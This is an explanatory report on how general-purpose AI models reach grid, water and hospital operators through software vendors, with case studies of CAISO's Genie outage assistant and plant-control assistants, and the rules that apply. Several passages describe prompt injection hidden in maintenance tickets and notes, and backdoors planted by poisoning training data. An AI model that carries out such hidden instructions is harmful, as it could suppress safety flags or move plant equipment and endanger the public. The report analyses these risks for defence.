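# General-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure: how they arrive through software vendors and which rules catch the risks

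## How general-purpose models reach grids, water systems and hospitals

Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals, transport and communications. The operator is the organization that runs such a service, such as a utility, grid operator or hospital. It answers to a sector regulator, a public body with authority over one kind of infrastructure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the sector regulator for the bulk power grid in the United States.

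Operators use some computers for office work such as billing, planning or patient records, and others to monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and breakers. Engineers call the second kind operational technology. Staff monitor and control remote equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. A fault in operational technology can cut off the water supply, which is more serious than a billing error.

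Grids, water systems and hospitals have used narrow AI programs for years, for example to forecast demand or detect a failing bearing. General-purpose models, also called foundation models, are newer. They are trained on broad data, and other companies build them into many different products. The best known are large language models, which take requests and answer in ordinary language. General-purpose models now help California's grid operator review outages, answer questions inside the control software of some water and power plants, and write text in hospital record systems.

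The model developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model. The vendor sells operators software or equipment that contains the model or connects to it. Operators mostly deal with vendors. In 2021, 53% of the EU companies that used AI had bought it as ready-to-use commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). That figure predates the spread of language models, but buying ready-made AI matters more now because few utilities or hospitals could train a general-purpose model themselves.

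### How far AI has spread

The closest official figure for infrastructure comes from the EU, where 34% of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. That figure covers every kind of AI, including older machine-learning programs that forecast demand. For the United States, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use by 19.8% of businesses in early May 2026 and by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. It gives separate figures for information, finance and retail, but not for utilities or hospitals.

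Both surveys rely on companies knowing whether they use AI. A water utility may answer that it uses none because it does not know that an update added a language model to its maintenance software.

How close AI models are to the machinery matters as much as how many are in use. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* maps these uses onto the Purdue Model, a long-established way of dividing an industrial site into layers. The layers run from sensors at level 0, through local controllers and supervisory control systems (SCADA), up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published the guidance in December 2025. Small predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes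 on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

Nine months later, Robert M. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, described AI as moving into the control loop, the cycle in which a system reads a sensor, decides and adjusts the equipment. He wrote that some companies were exploring the use of AI agents, software that acts on its own, in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial sites, and he does not separate language models from other AI, so his account shows the direction of change but not its extent.

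*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is fair, but the present case is harder because a utility may not know that its vendor's software contains a general-purpose model, whereas a utility that put a substation online usually knew it had done so.

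### Along the supply chain

The developer of a model knows the most about what data went into it, which tests it did badly on and which version is live, but publishes only some of this. Developers usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Buyers who get AI this way may have little or no view of how a model was built, what data it relies on or how its developer updates it, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford University research centre. Some developers instead release the model as a file that anyone can download. A vendor that downloads the file can keep running the same version, but it still inherits behaviour it did not shape.

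The cloud host is next in the chain. It runs the model on its own machines and is sometimes also the model's developer. The host knows where the computation happens and which version answered a given request, but the traffic it receives comes from a vendor's account and need not reveal that the vendor serves a water utility. As a result, the operator cannot see the model, and the developer often does not know what depends on it.

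The software vendor picks the model, writes the standing instructions that steer it, decides which data it may read, and sells the result under its own product name. In guidance on AI supply chains, ASD's ACSC (2025) and partner agencies from seven other countries note that vendors often have to source the training data, model, infrastructure and other services from further suppliers. The agencies want customers to identify all of these, including subcontractors. The purchase paperwork may omit the model's name and version, because it describes the product the customer is buying, such as a maintenance tool or a records system.

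The usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for such a list when the software contains AI. They include the model's name, version, producer, date of last update and known weaknesses, as well as the outside services the system calls. They also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. WaterISAC, in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, told water utilities that they can use such a list to see which external services a tool brings with it.

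An operator with a complete list would know most of what the vendor knows about the model's identity, but vendors don't have to supply one because the G7 contents are voluntary. If the producer gives no version number, the correct entry is "unknown". An operator can check the hash only against a file it holds, so it can't check the hash of a model that its vendor calls in the cloud.

An installer then fits the product to the site. The installer may be a system integrator, which combines equipment from several suppliers into one working system, or a contractor that manages the operator's computers. The installer opens the network connections, selects the plant data that the assistant reads, and sets whether the assistant can only read or also make changes. These settings determine how much damage a wrong answer can do. Unless the contract requires a handover, the record of them may stay in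 the installer's project files.

The operator is the last link in the supply chain and usually knows the least about the model, though it knows its own plant best. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations in industries such as finance, transport and defence, and 78% of them had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, and the respondents were attending a workshop on the subject, so they were probably more alert to it than most. Knowledge can also get lost inside the operator. At a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another.

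### Four ways in

A general-purpose model can reach an operator by any of these routes:

- The vendor adds a feature to software that the operator already uses. The assistant arrives with an ordinary update, and no one at the operator makes a fresh decision to buy AI.
- The vendor installs a server with a model on it at the operator's site. Data can then stay on the premises, but the vendor normally still chooses and updates the model.
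- A connector lets an outside model read plant data. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an AI model reads data from other software and calls its functions, so the model at the far end can be any that the user prefers.
- A contractor or employee uses a tool of their own, for instance by pasting an alarm log into a public chatbot. Plexal and GCSCC class this unofficial use as a blind spot for security teams, and no purchasing rule will find it.

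### Five failures

Five things can go wrong, and they call for different safeguards.

1. A wrong output that someone acts on. An assistant summarises two hundred alarms and omits the one from a failing pump, so the shift lets the pump run.
2. An unannounced change to the model. The vendor moves to a newer model overnight, and a tool that used to flag clashing line outages stops flagging them.
3. Tampering. An attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance ticket, and the assistant that reads the ticket carries it out.
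4. One fault that hits many operators at once. Sixty water utilities use the same assistant and receive the same bad dosing advice on the same morning.
5. Loss of access to the model. The supplier switches the service off, and a hospital's night staff must write the notes that the software used to draft.

The standard safeguard against wrong outputs is a person who checks them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this, but they also describe how that person becomes less effective, because false alarms distract them and their manual skills fade when the software does the work. This check is likely to be strongest in the first month and weaker in the third year.

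Engineers already know the problem of drift, in which a model's answers get worse because the plant has changed and the model has not. An unannounced model replacement can change the answers even when the plant stays the same. This is hard to notice with language models because their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers on the same day. An operator who sees an odd reply cannot easily tell whether it came from chance or a new version. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask vendors where the models are hosted, whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and how to turn AI features off. They also say vendors should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Their list does not include notice that the vendor has replaced the model.

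Attackers can tamper with a model long before it reaches an operator. They can poison its training data or alter the model itself to plant a hidden trigger, and the model then behaves normally in every test until the trigger appears. ASD's ACSC and its partners report that model files containing malicious code still get past security checks on popular sharing sites. Ordinary software components carry the same risk. In 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package that imitated part of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI, and it stole data from people who installed it.

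A shared fault is the hardest failure for a single operator to see, because each operator knows only its own supplier. Two utilities with different vendors may depend on the same model without knowing it. Pendleton and colleagues worry about this concentration as AI investment flows to a handful of companies, and they cite several large cloud outages as a warning.

Loss of access may be the mildest of the five risks for an office assistant, but it can be more serious for an infrastructure operator. Lee asks operators whether they could run by hand or on older systems if a market correction took away an AI supplier overnight. A government can also cut off a model, as happened in June 2026. Whether an operator could keep running depends on how long it has relied on the software and whether staff still practice the old procedure.

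### Where the law can take hold

The law can bind the operator. The sector regulator then tells a utility what to secure, record and report, and punishes it for lapses. This makes one body clearly responsible, under an inspector who knows the industry, but the operator must pass the demands on to its vendors by contract. The supply-chain guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners suggests contract terms such as audit rights and continuity requirements, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. A large grid company may win those terms, but a town waterworks will probably take the vendor's standard ones. The CSET workshop found that differences in resources between operators strongly affect how well they can manage AI risk.

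The law can regulate the product itself, as it does when a maker must show that a medical device is safe before selling it. Such a rule applies directly to the vendor if the software meets the legal definition of the product. Software that only advises a person may not meet that definition, and approval at the time of sale is weak evidence that a replacement model installed a year later is safe.

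Newer laws bind the model developer. A duty on the developer covers every product built on its model, which no utility could achieve by contract. But the developer does not install the assistant at a water plant and may not know that it is there. The United States had not designated the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure when the group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for that step in August 2026 (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). The group defines the sector as everything from training to deployment, so the designation could cover vendors as well as developers.

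A software vendor that neither runs the infrastructure nor trained the model can fall outside the rules for operators and model developers. If its software also does not count as a regulated product, only its contracts bind it.

Regulators oversee some software vendors, directly or indirectly. Some vendors make products that a regulator must approve, the North American grid's rules reach vendors indirectly through what utilities must ask of them, and EU finance law puts certain technology suppliers under direct supervision. The cases in this report test whether other vendors have no regulator overseeing them, which is most likely where the software only gives advice and the operator is too small to bargain.

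## California's grid operator and its outage-review assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) manages the high-voltage grid for about 80% of California and part of Nevada. It balances supply and demand and runs a wholesale electricity market. Since 2025 it has worked with Open Access Technology International (OATI), a Minnesota company whose software it already used to manage outages, on an assistant named Genie. Genie uses large language models to help staff review requests to take power lines and generators out of service.

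### What an outage request is

Crews usually have to switch equipment off before they can repair it, so power companies file outage requests asking to do so. California ISO's *Outage Coordination Process* (2020) requires each request to identify the equipment, give the start and end times, mark the boundaries of the switched-off section and describe the work. Companies also file requests to derate equipment, or run it below its normal capacity. Customers normally don't notice, because the rest of the grid carries the load.

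The review matters because outages that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose two lines and a small power plant supply a valley. Either one line or the plant can safely shut down for maintenance. If both are out on the same day, the valley depends on the remaining line, and one lightning strike can black it out.

CAISO looks for such clashes on its own grid and, under the name RC West, across much of the western United States, where it is the reliability coordinator. Engineers simulate the grid with the equipment out of service, then simulate the loss of something else. An outage may go ahead only after these studies show that the grid would stay within its limits. Breaching some of those limits could cause cascading outages, in which one failure sets off the next.

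The studies begin 90 to 120 days ahead and continue until the last few days. When engineers find a clash, they mark the request "Conflicts Identified", and CAISO denies it unless the companies solve the problem in time.

Under California ISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024), operators also confirm with each company the night before that the next day's outage list matches the work its crews will do. One reason is that requests companies send from their own software sometimes fail to register in CAISO's system. At about 6 p.m. each day, grid managers also scan the next day's reports for keywords and work out how each outage may affect supply, according to GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid*, a San Diego Union-Tribune story from July 2025.

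Reading the crews' notes matters because a simulation covers only the equipment entered in it. If a note mentions a second breaker that is missing from the form's equipment list, a careful reader may catch a discrepancy that the study doesn't show.

### From pilot to production

OATI announced the pilot in July 2025. Latitude Media reported that month that OATI had held listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff and trained Genie's models on CAISO's past outages, operating procedures and internal dictionary. OATI then wrote artificial test cases. CAISO's operators were testing four AI agents one at a time, including one that picked out keywords and another that looked for similar past outages. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice president, said the company did not want to build one giant system before checking its accuracy, because AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false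 statements.

CAISO has confirmed the pilot in its own documents. In December 2025, its chief executive described a pilot that used large language models to help manage planned maintenance requests (Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). In a memo to the board that month, he listed it among the year's highlights and said that CAISO would explore in 2026 how AI could help operators and speed up the studies for connecting new power plants (Mainzer (2025), in *CEO report*).

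The account of what happened next comes mainly from the vendor, OATI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro (2026), an OATI senior vice president, describes a panel that OATI convened at an engineering conference in Montreal and reports that Genie is now in production at CAISO. Gopakumar Gopinathan, a senior adviser at CAISO, presented the work there, so the operator backed the presentation, but the published figures come from OATI's write-up. In its own review of 2026, California ISO (2026) lists "artificial intelligence readiness" among the year's investments in its control centre programme.

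### How Genie works

Khuhro describes four kinds of agent:

- The workflow agent runs every night. It goes through the outages, marks anomalies and writes a report with the context for each.
- The advisor agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages. It first retrieves relevant documents and then answers from them with citations.
- The reconnaissance agent, which OATI calls Recon, monitors critical outages and alerts staff when changing conditions raise a reliability concern.
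- Autonomous agents combine analysis, monitoring and advice. They start when a set event occurs or when the orchestrator triggers them.

The orchestrator is the program that coordinates the agents and lets them share context. For example, if the nightly report flags work on a line, the advisor can take that into account when a reviewer asks about the same line in the morning.

Each night, Genie first compares the wording of outage requests, including free-form notes, with CAISO's dictionary of operating terms. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model and how it may affect the market, then compares the request with earlier outages on the same equipment. If something does not match, it flags the request. The report is ready before reviewers start their day.

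Reviewers reach Genie through a chat window, the nightly report and a map, all within the outage management system they already use. The map shows how much spare generating capacity each area has, a view that CAISO's reliability staff did not have before. Understanding questions in the chat window can take local knowledge. Khuhro's example is "Which outages impact COI?" Here COI means the California-Oregon Intertie, a link between the two states' grids, but a general chatbot might take it to mean "certificate of insurance."

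Each recommendation comes with its evidence, and the reviewer makes the decision. The agents described as "autonomous" start work on their own but cannot approve an outage.

### What the figures measure

RC West receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend a total of around 40 hours reviewing them for each outage day. That averages about three and a half minutes for each of 700 new requests, though some surely take seconds and others an hour.

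Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or less than a second each. These requests are for outages due to start the next day, unlike the 500 generation requests, which are new filings for any date. Khuhro adds that looking up a procedure or wiring diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes.

The eight minutes are computing time and exclude the time a reviewer spends reading the report and following up its flags. Thakur told Latitude Media that the first measure of success would be whether Genie cut the total time operators spend on reviews. The 40 hours would be a natural baseline for that comparison, but Khuhro gives no figure for the hours after Genie went live, and no error rate.

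### Which model is inside

OATI runs Genie only in its own data centres, which already held CAISO's data. In 2025 the company said these centres followed the North American grid's security standards voluntarily, so it is unclear whether the standards cover a tool like Genie.

The identity of Genie's base model, the general-purpose model that OATI started from, does not appear to be public. OATI's launch release says that OATI and CAISO would evaluate and select models together, but names none. Mainzer refers to models "such as the one powering ChatGPT" as an example, without saying which model Genie uses. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk by CAISO and OATI, lists model selection as a topic but does not give the result.

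The assistant's model runs solely on OATI's servers, so it is more likely to be a downloadable model than one reached through its developer's API. If so, OATI controls when the model changes.

CAISO presumably knows more than the public, since it took part in the selection. Outsiders cannot look up the model's known weaknesses or tell whether another grid operator's assistant uses the same one.

### One missed conflict a night

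The most serious error for an outage reviewer is a false negative, a real conflict that the tool fails to flag. The following example uses invented percentages, not measurements of Genie, to show how a small miss rate adds up.

Suppose that 500 requests come up for review and 25 of them (5%) contain a hidden conflict. If the tool misses 4% of the conflicts, it flags 24 and passes one. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 475 harmless requests, that adds about 24 false alarms. The reviewers then have 48 flagged requests, half of them false alarms, and 452 unflagged ones that include one real conflict.

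| What reviewers read | Requests read per night | Conflicts that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests only | 48 | At least 1 a night, about 365 a year |
| Flagged requests and 50 random others | 98 | About 8 in 9 of the tool's misses |
| Everything | 500 | About 1 every 25 nights, if reviewers also miss 4% and their errors are independent |

If reviewers read only the flagged requests, they read 90% less but never see the conflict the tool missed. Reading every request gives the best protection but saves little time. Even then the figure is optimistic, because a badly worded note may mislead both the tool and the reviewer. A reviewer who has just seen the tool pass a request may also read it less carefully, a problem researchers have studied in hospitals.

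The random sample catches few of the tool's misses, but it lets CAISO estimate how many there are. Over a month, reviewers would find about three conflicts that the tool had passed, which would suggest a total of roughly 30. Without some check of unflagged requests, the tool would appear to miss nothing until something went wrong on the grid.

A missed conflict would rarely cause a blackout. CAISO's engineering studies are a separate check that may catch it first. *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*, by Phipps, who directs grid operations at CAISO, describes a program that tests the live grid against possible failures every five minutes. If the studies miss the conflict, this program can detect the danger once the equipment is out of service, but operators then have minutes to respond instead of a day. They may have to cancel work at short notice or pay for costlier generation.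 The worst case is a conflict that the tool and the studies both miss because they rely on the same wrong entry.

### How far the safeguards go

OATI and CAISO have a reasonable case for their approach. They tested the agents separately, so they could trace an error to one task. Genie cites its sources, and reviewers can overrule it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, had called for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before such tools entered control rooms. A CAISO employee was one of the report's industry reviewers, and the pilot broadly followed its advice.

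Someone at the Montreal session asked how to test for missed events. The panel recommended comparing AI results with established methods and validating each use separately in each grid area. It also described human reviewers as a second line of defence. Comparison and validation can produce a miss rate if operators run them on enough known conflicts and publish the result. Human reviewers can catch missed events only if they look at requests that the tool did not flag. Genie's citations help them check the statements it makes, but not find the conflicts it leaves out.

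When a study by CAISO's engineers differs from a power company's study and nobody can find a technical error, CAISO's existing rule is to use the more conservative result. Applying such a rule to Genie would make reviewers take every flag seriously, but it would not help when Genie fails to flag a problem.

Wrong answers are one of the five failures, and the case bears on the other four as well.

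Khuhro writes that operators' feedback guides Genie's development and that nobody should retrain a control-room model blindly on live data. That rules out one kind of unannounced change, but OATI could still replace the base model with a newer one. Khuhro does not say whether OATI must first tell CAISO or repeat the tests.

Private data centres keep out some attackers, but Genie reads maintenance notes from many outside companies. Someone who broke into one company's filing account could hide an instruction to the model in a note. Because reviewers have final authority, the instruction couldn't get an outage approved, but it might keep Genie from raising a flag. *Artificial Intelligence*, a CAISO staff article by Nambiar, also lists compromised foundation models among the supply-chain risks.

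One weakness in Genie could affect reviews for every company in RC West's area on the same night. The Union-Tribune reports that OATI also has a 95% share of the bulk power transmission segment, but does not explain how the share was measured. The company plans to extend Genie's design to other grid and market work. It has separately sought federal funding for several grid projects, including AI-enhanced dispatch, which chooses which power plants run (Martucci 2026, *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity*). An error in dispatch would affect the physical grid sooner than an error in a nightly report.

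**Loss of access.** If Genie runs on a downloaded model, it would keep working after the model's developer closed its online service, but CAISO would still depend on OATI. If Genie failed, reviewers could return to the manual method, provided CAISO kept enough trained people to do 40 hours of work a day.

### Other control-room assistants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, has built aLLarMa, an assistant that lets operators ask questions about alarms and network data in plain English. A screen shown in EPRI (2026) puts the question, a table of results and the model's explanation side by side, so an operator can compare the explanation with the data. The software keeps operational data apart from the language model. It can run on a utility's own server or laptop with a downloadable model, or call a leading commercial model from a private cloud.

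EPRI says in its slides that built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" but gives no test results. Even an assistant that invents nothing can leave out an important alarm. EPRI lets anyone try aLLarMa online, so outsiders can look for such omissions.

Another EPRI tool, Raphson, helps engineers run grid planning studies. It can connect to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the user's own computer. A utility that chooses the model knows which one it is using and can switch if it loses access, though it should then repeat its tests.

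Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has concentrated on the grid data that models use and on checking their answers. Its researcher Alex Anderson told the Montreal panel that language models contain a good deal of information about power systems but produce data categories that do not exist and sometimes write queries in the wrong language. The laboratory therefore organises grid data under the Common Information Model, an open standard vocabulary for power equipment and measurements. Agents read that data and use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call conventional power-flow solvers, which calculate how electricity will move through the grid.

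In this design, an agent looks for overloaded lines or voltage problems, proposes a remedy and then has the solver test it against further equipment failures. The solver can expose a bad recommendation even when the language model's explanation is persuasive. It needs current data, because with yesterday's list of outages it would produce precise results that don't match the current grid. For outage review, the solver would also have to test the requests that the language model had found no problem with.

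## AI assistants in water and power plant control software

Genie reads outage paperwork, and engineers still study each outage before a line is switched off. Assistants in plant control software are closer to the machinery, because staff at water treatment works and power stations use that software all day to watch tank levels, start pumps and answer alarms. Some makers of this software now build a language model into it, and others let an outside model connect to it.

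A vendor that supplies the model can test the whole product before selling it. If the vendor supplies only the connection, each plant chooses its own model and may run a combination that no other plant uses.

### A model inside the control system

Emerson, an American automation company, sells its Ovation control platform to power stations and to water and wastewater plants. In July 2025 it launched the Ovation Virtual Advisor, which it called the first generative AI advisor built into an automation system for those industries (Emerson, 2025). A utility needs Ovation 4.0 or later, a server supplied by Emerson and a subscription to use the assistant, so it is unlikely to be installed unnoticed in a routine update.

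Emerson's product page, *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, describes an assistant that can access a plant's live operating conditions, configuration and history. Staff type questions in ordinary language. The assistant also monitors the health of the control system, including controllers, workstations, software and network, and suggests steps when something looks wrong. It records the problem, its recommendation and what the operator did, and a utility could use that log to work out how often the advice was right. Each plant can also upload its own procedures and tune the answers.

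The model runs on the Emerson server at the site, so plant data stays on the premises and the assistant doesn't need the public cloud. Emerson says local AI also ensures "deterministic behavior", which would mean that the same question always gets the same answer. Running a model locally does not do that by itself, because randomness is a setting in the software that runs the model. Local hosting does keep the model version the same until someone installs another.

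Emerson doesn't name the general-purpose model it started from, so a utility would have to ask before it could look up that model's known weaknesses. Emerson describes pre-trained models based on its own and its customers' system information. Users remain responsible for checking the assistant's output. Emerson says the design can accommodate "agentic" additions.

### A connector for any model

Inductive Automation, a California company, makes Ignition, a SCADA platform used in many industries. In September 2025 the company announced an add-on that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to let an AI model access tags, databases and configuration settings (Inductive Automation, 2025). A tag is a named data point that holds one value, such as the level in a tank.

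In the early version, which came out in early 2026, the connection works like this:

1. An engineer writes a script, called a tool, and a short description so that the model can tell when to use it.
2. The engineer lists which tools the server offers and creates a key, a long password for the program that will connect.
3. Someone asks a question in a chat program. The model picks a tool, Ignition runs the script, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the answer.

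Inductive Automation released the early-access version of its MCP module free on its forum, without support or ready-made tools. *MCP Module Early Access* reports a survey of the first users. About three quarters were controls or automation engineers, and a similar share connected through Claude Desktop, a chat program from the model developer Anthropic. One user who shared a set of home-made tools advised against using them in production yet. The company first planned a full release for 2026, but its staff now expect it in February 2027, with a web page for configuration and some of the company's own tools.

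Siemens offers an MCP server for WinCC OA, its SCADA software, and names OpenAI, Claude, Gemini and AWS Bedrock as services that can connect. Bedrock is Amazon's hosting service for models from several developers. Siemens markets the design to manufacturers rather than waterworks. The listed functions include "controlled execution of operational commands", so the connection can do more than fetch data.

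### Reading and writing

An assistant with read access can fetch a tank level or last night's alarms, while one with write access can start a pump or change a setpoint, the target value that a controller maintains. Read-only access removes the fastest way for a model to cause harm, because its mistakes can affect the pump only if a person acts on them.

Operators do act on the assistant's suggestions, so it can contribute to harm without controlling any equipment. Suppose the sampling tube of a chlorine sensor clogs and the reading drops. The assistant reads the low figure correctly and suggests a higher dose. A tired operator raises the dose without taking a hand sample, and the water ends up with too much chlorine.

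Reading plant data can also move it out of the plant, because if the assistant's model runs in the cloud, whatever the tools return goes there with the question. An assistant needs network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic to answer detailed questions about a plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that this material keeps its value for years and is very useful to attackers.

In Ignition, an engineer writes the script behind each tool, and that script determines whether the tool reads a value or changes one. The model receives only the tool's name and description. The setup instructions show a one-character shortcut that gives the model access to every tool in a project. Inductive Automation recommends the shortcut for testing and lets engineers list individual tools instead. If a plant keeps the shortcut and someone later adds a tool that starts a pump, the model can start the pump without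 anyone having decided to allow it.

About 80% of the early users wanted the connection for project development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens. The model can still affect the plant this way, but more slowly, because an engineer has to install the script it drafts. The script may then run for years. A read-only rule for live data does not cover these scripts, so the engineer has to catch any problems when reviewing the code.

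### Who tests the combination

Emerson can test its model with its own control software, but once a plant uploads procedures and tunes the answers, it runs a version Emerson has not tested.

With a connector, testing is split among several companies. Model developers test their models on general tasks, and the SCADA vendor can test that its server passes requests correctly. Only the utility or its integrator can test how the chosen model works with this town's tags and this engineer's scripts, and Inductive Automation gives early users no support.

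CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to test on separate equipment before anything goes into the live plant. To test a chat assistant, a utility could write fifty questions about its own plant that its staff can already answer. Because the assistant's answers vary, the utility would ask each question five times. Checking the 250 answers at two minutes each would take a little over eight hours, and the utility would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. Even if the model got every question right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual statistical rule for fifty independent tries with no failures. A large power company can spare a day for this work, but a town with one licensed operator may not be able to.

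### Both designs against the five failures

| Failure | Vendor supplies the model (Ovation Virtual Advisor) | Vendor supplies the connection (Ignition, WinCC OA) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output that someone acts on | The vendor can test the model with the control software; site tuning weakens that test | Only the utility or its integrator can test the pairing |
| Unannounced change | The model changes only when someone updates the server | A cloud developer can update or retire the model; a chat program may switch to a newer one |
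| Tampering | An attacker would need the vendor's updates, the server or the uploaded documents | Anyone with the key can call the tools it allows; text from the plant can carry hidden instructions |
| One fault at many operators | Every customer may have the same base model | Customers of rival SCADA vendors may all attach the same model |
| Loss of access | The assistant survives an internet outage; it still depends on the vendor for repairs and renewal | The assistant stops when the cloud service does; the utility can attach another model, then test again |

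The local design does better on unannounced changes and loss of access, two failures that a small plant would struggle to handle on its own. However, it makes the customer depend on one company for the server, the model and every fix. The connector design lets a utility change models, but this helps little unless the utility can run the tests.

Hidden instructions in maintenance notes are a risk here, as they are for Genie. If the model has only read-only tools, the damage might be a false answer or a leak of plant data. If it can also send commands, the instructions could cause it to move equipment.

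Ordinary control carries on in both designs if the assistant fails, because controllers and SCADA screens don't need it.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks

The closest thing to a rulebook for these products is the joint guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners issued on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should learn its particular risks, train their staff and agree who is responsible for what among the operator, the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator.
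2. Consider whether AI belongs in the plant at all. Operators should see whether an established tool would do the job, protect their plant data and question their vendors.
3. Set up governance and testing. AI should go through the same security audits as other systems, and leadership, engineers and security staff should all have a part.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should list their AI components, log inputs and outputs, and decide in advance when a process goes back to ordinary automation or manual control.

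The agencies want vendors to spell out every AI feature in the contract and supply a software bill of materials. They also suggest a written policy covering where plant data is stored and whether the vendor may train models on it. Operators, rather than vendors, should control when an AI feature is on.

Emerson's local server fits much of this advice, but a cloud model behind a connector fits less well. The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outsiders host. They also prefer systems that push selected data out of the plant over ones that let an outside program connect into it, whereas an MCP server answers requests as they arrive. An engineer could meet that preference by running the server on a copy of the data outside the control network, which would also prevent it from sending commands to the plant.

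Buyers cannot rely on a certificate to show that an AI system is safe for an industrial plant. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards these plants need.

The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements, so a utility breaks no rule by ignoring it. The listed contributors include BP, Cisco and several security companies, but not Emerson, Siemens, Inductive Automation or any developer of a leading language model. A vendor that won't answer the questions risks losing a sale, but a small customer may have no other supplier.

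### Who regulates a water system's software

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants in US drinking water, and states do most of the enforcement and license the people who run the plants. A utility must meet those limits whatever software it uses, and no federal agency approves the software.

Congress came closest to addressing this subject in America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. The Act requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and other automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. They must certify to the EPA that they have done both, and review both every five years. The EPA receives only the certification, and the Act sets no minimum level of security. A utility could describe an AI assistant in its assessment, but the Act doesn't require it to name the model. The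 requirement doesn't cover wastewater plants or smaller drinking water systems.

In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further with a memorandum telling states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association challenged it in court. An appeals court suspended the memorandum that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

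Resistance to federal rules is partly practical, because most of the country's roughly 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers are small. Lawmakers have hesitated for nearly two decades to put new requirements on the smallest (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). The EPA is therefore responsible for the sector's security without having the powers to match, Senator Adam Schiff's office argues in its *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026).

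### The 2026 intrusions

In April 2026, the EPA and three other agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were disrupting operational technology at water systems (EPA, 2026). A larger wave of attacks began in late July. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run pumps and valves) that utilities had left reachable from the internet. Staff could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI, 2026), written with the EPA, reports incidents in at least seven states, with effects including pressure loss and flooding.

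By 4 August, water systems in at least 12 states had faced cyberattacks, but water supply and treatment had not been widely disrupted, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that hackers targeted in July, according to *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). Successful break-ins were probably fewer. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of under 2,000 people, hackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. The 2018 Act does not require risk assessments for water systems as small as Braham's.

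In their alerts of 30 July, the FBI and CISA pointed to exposed controllers and weak passwords and did not mention AI assistants in the plants. CISA said on 19 August that hackers were using AI to make attacks on Siemens equipment easier.

The plants shared a type of controller and, in several cases, similar network setups from outside contractors. The FBI warned that these similarities could let attackers use the same method against one customer after another. CISA (2026) also told utilities to look for undocumented cellular modems that staff, vendors or integrators had installed. An AI connector could also go undocumented, for example if an integrator sets one up for a trial and its key still works after the trial ends.

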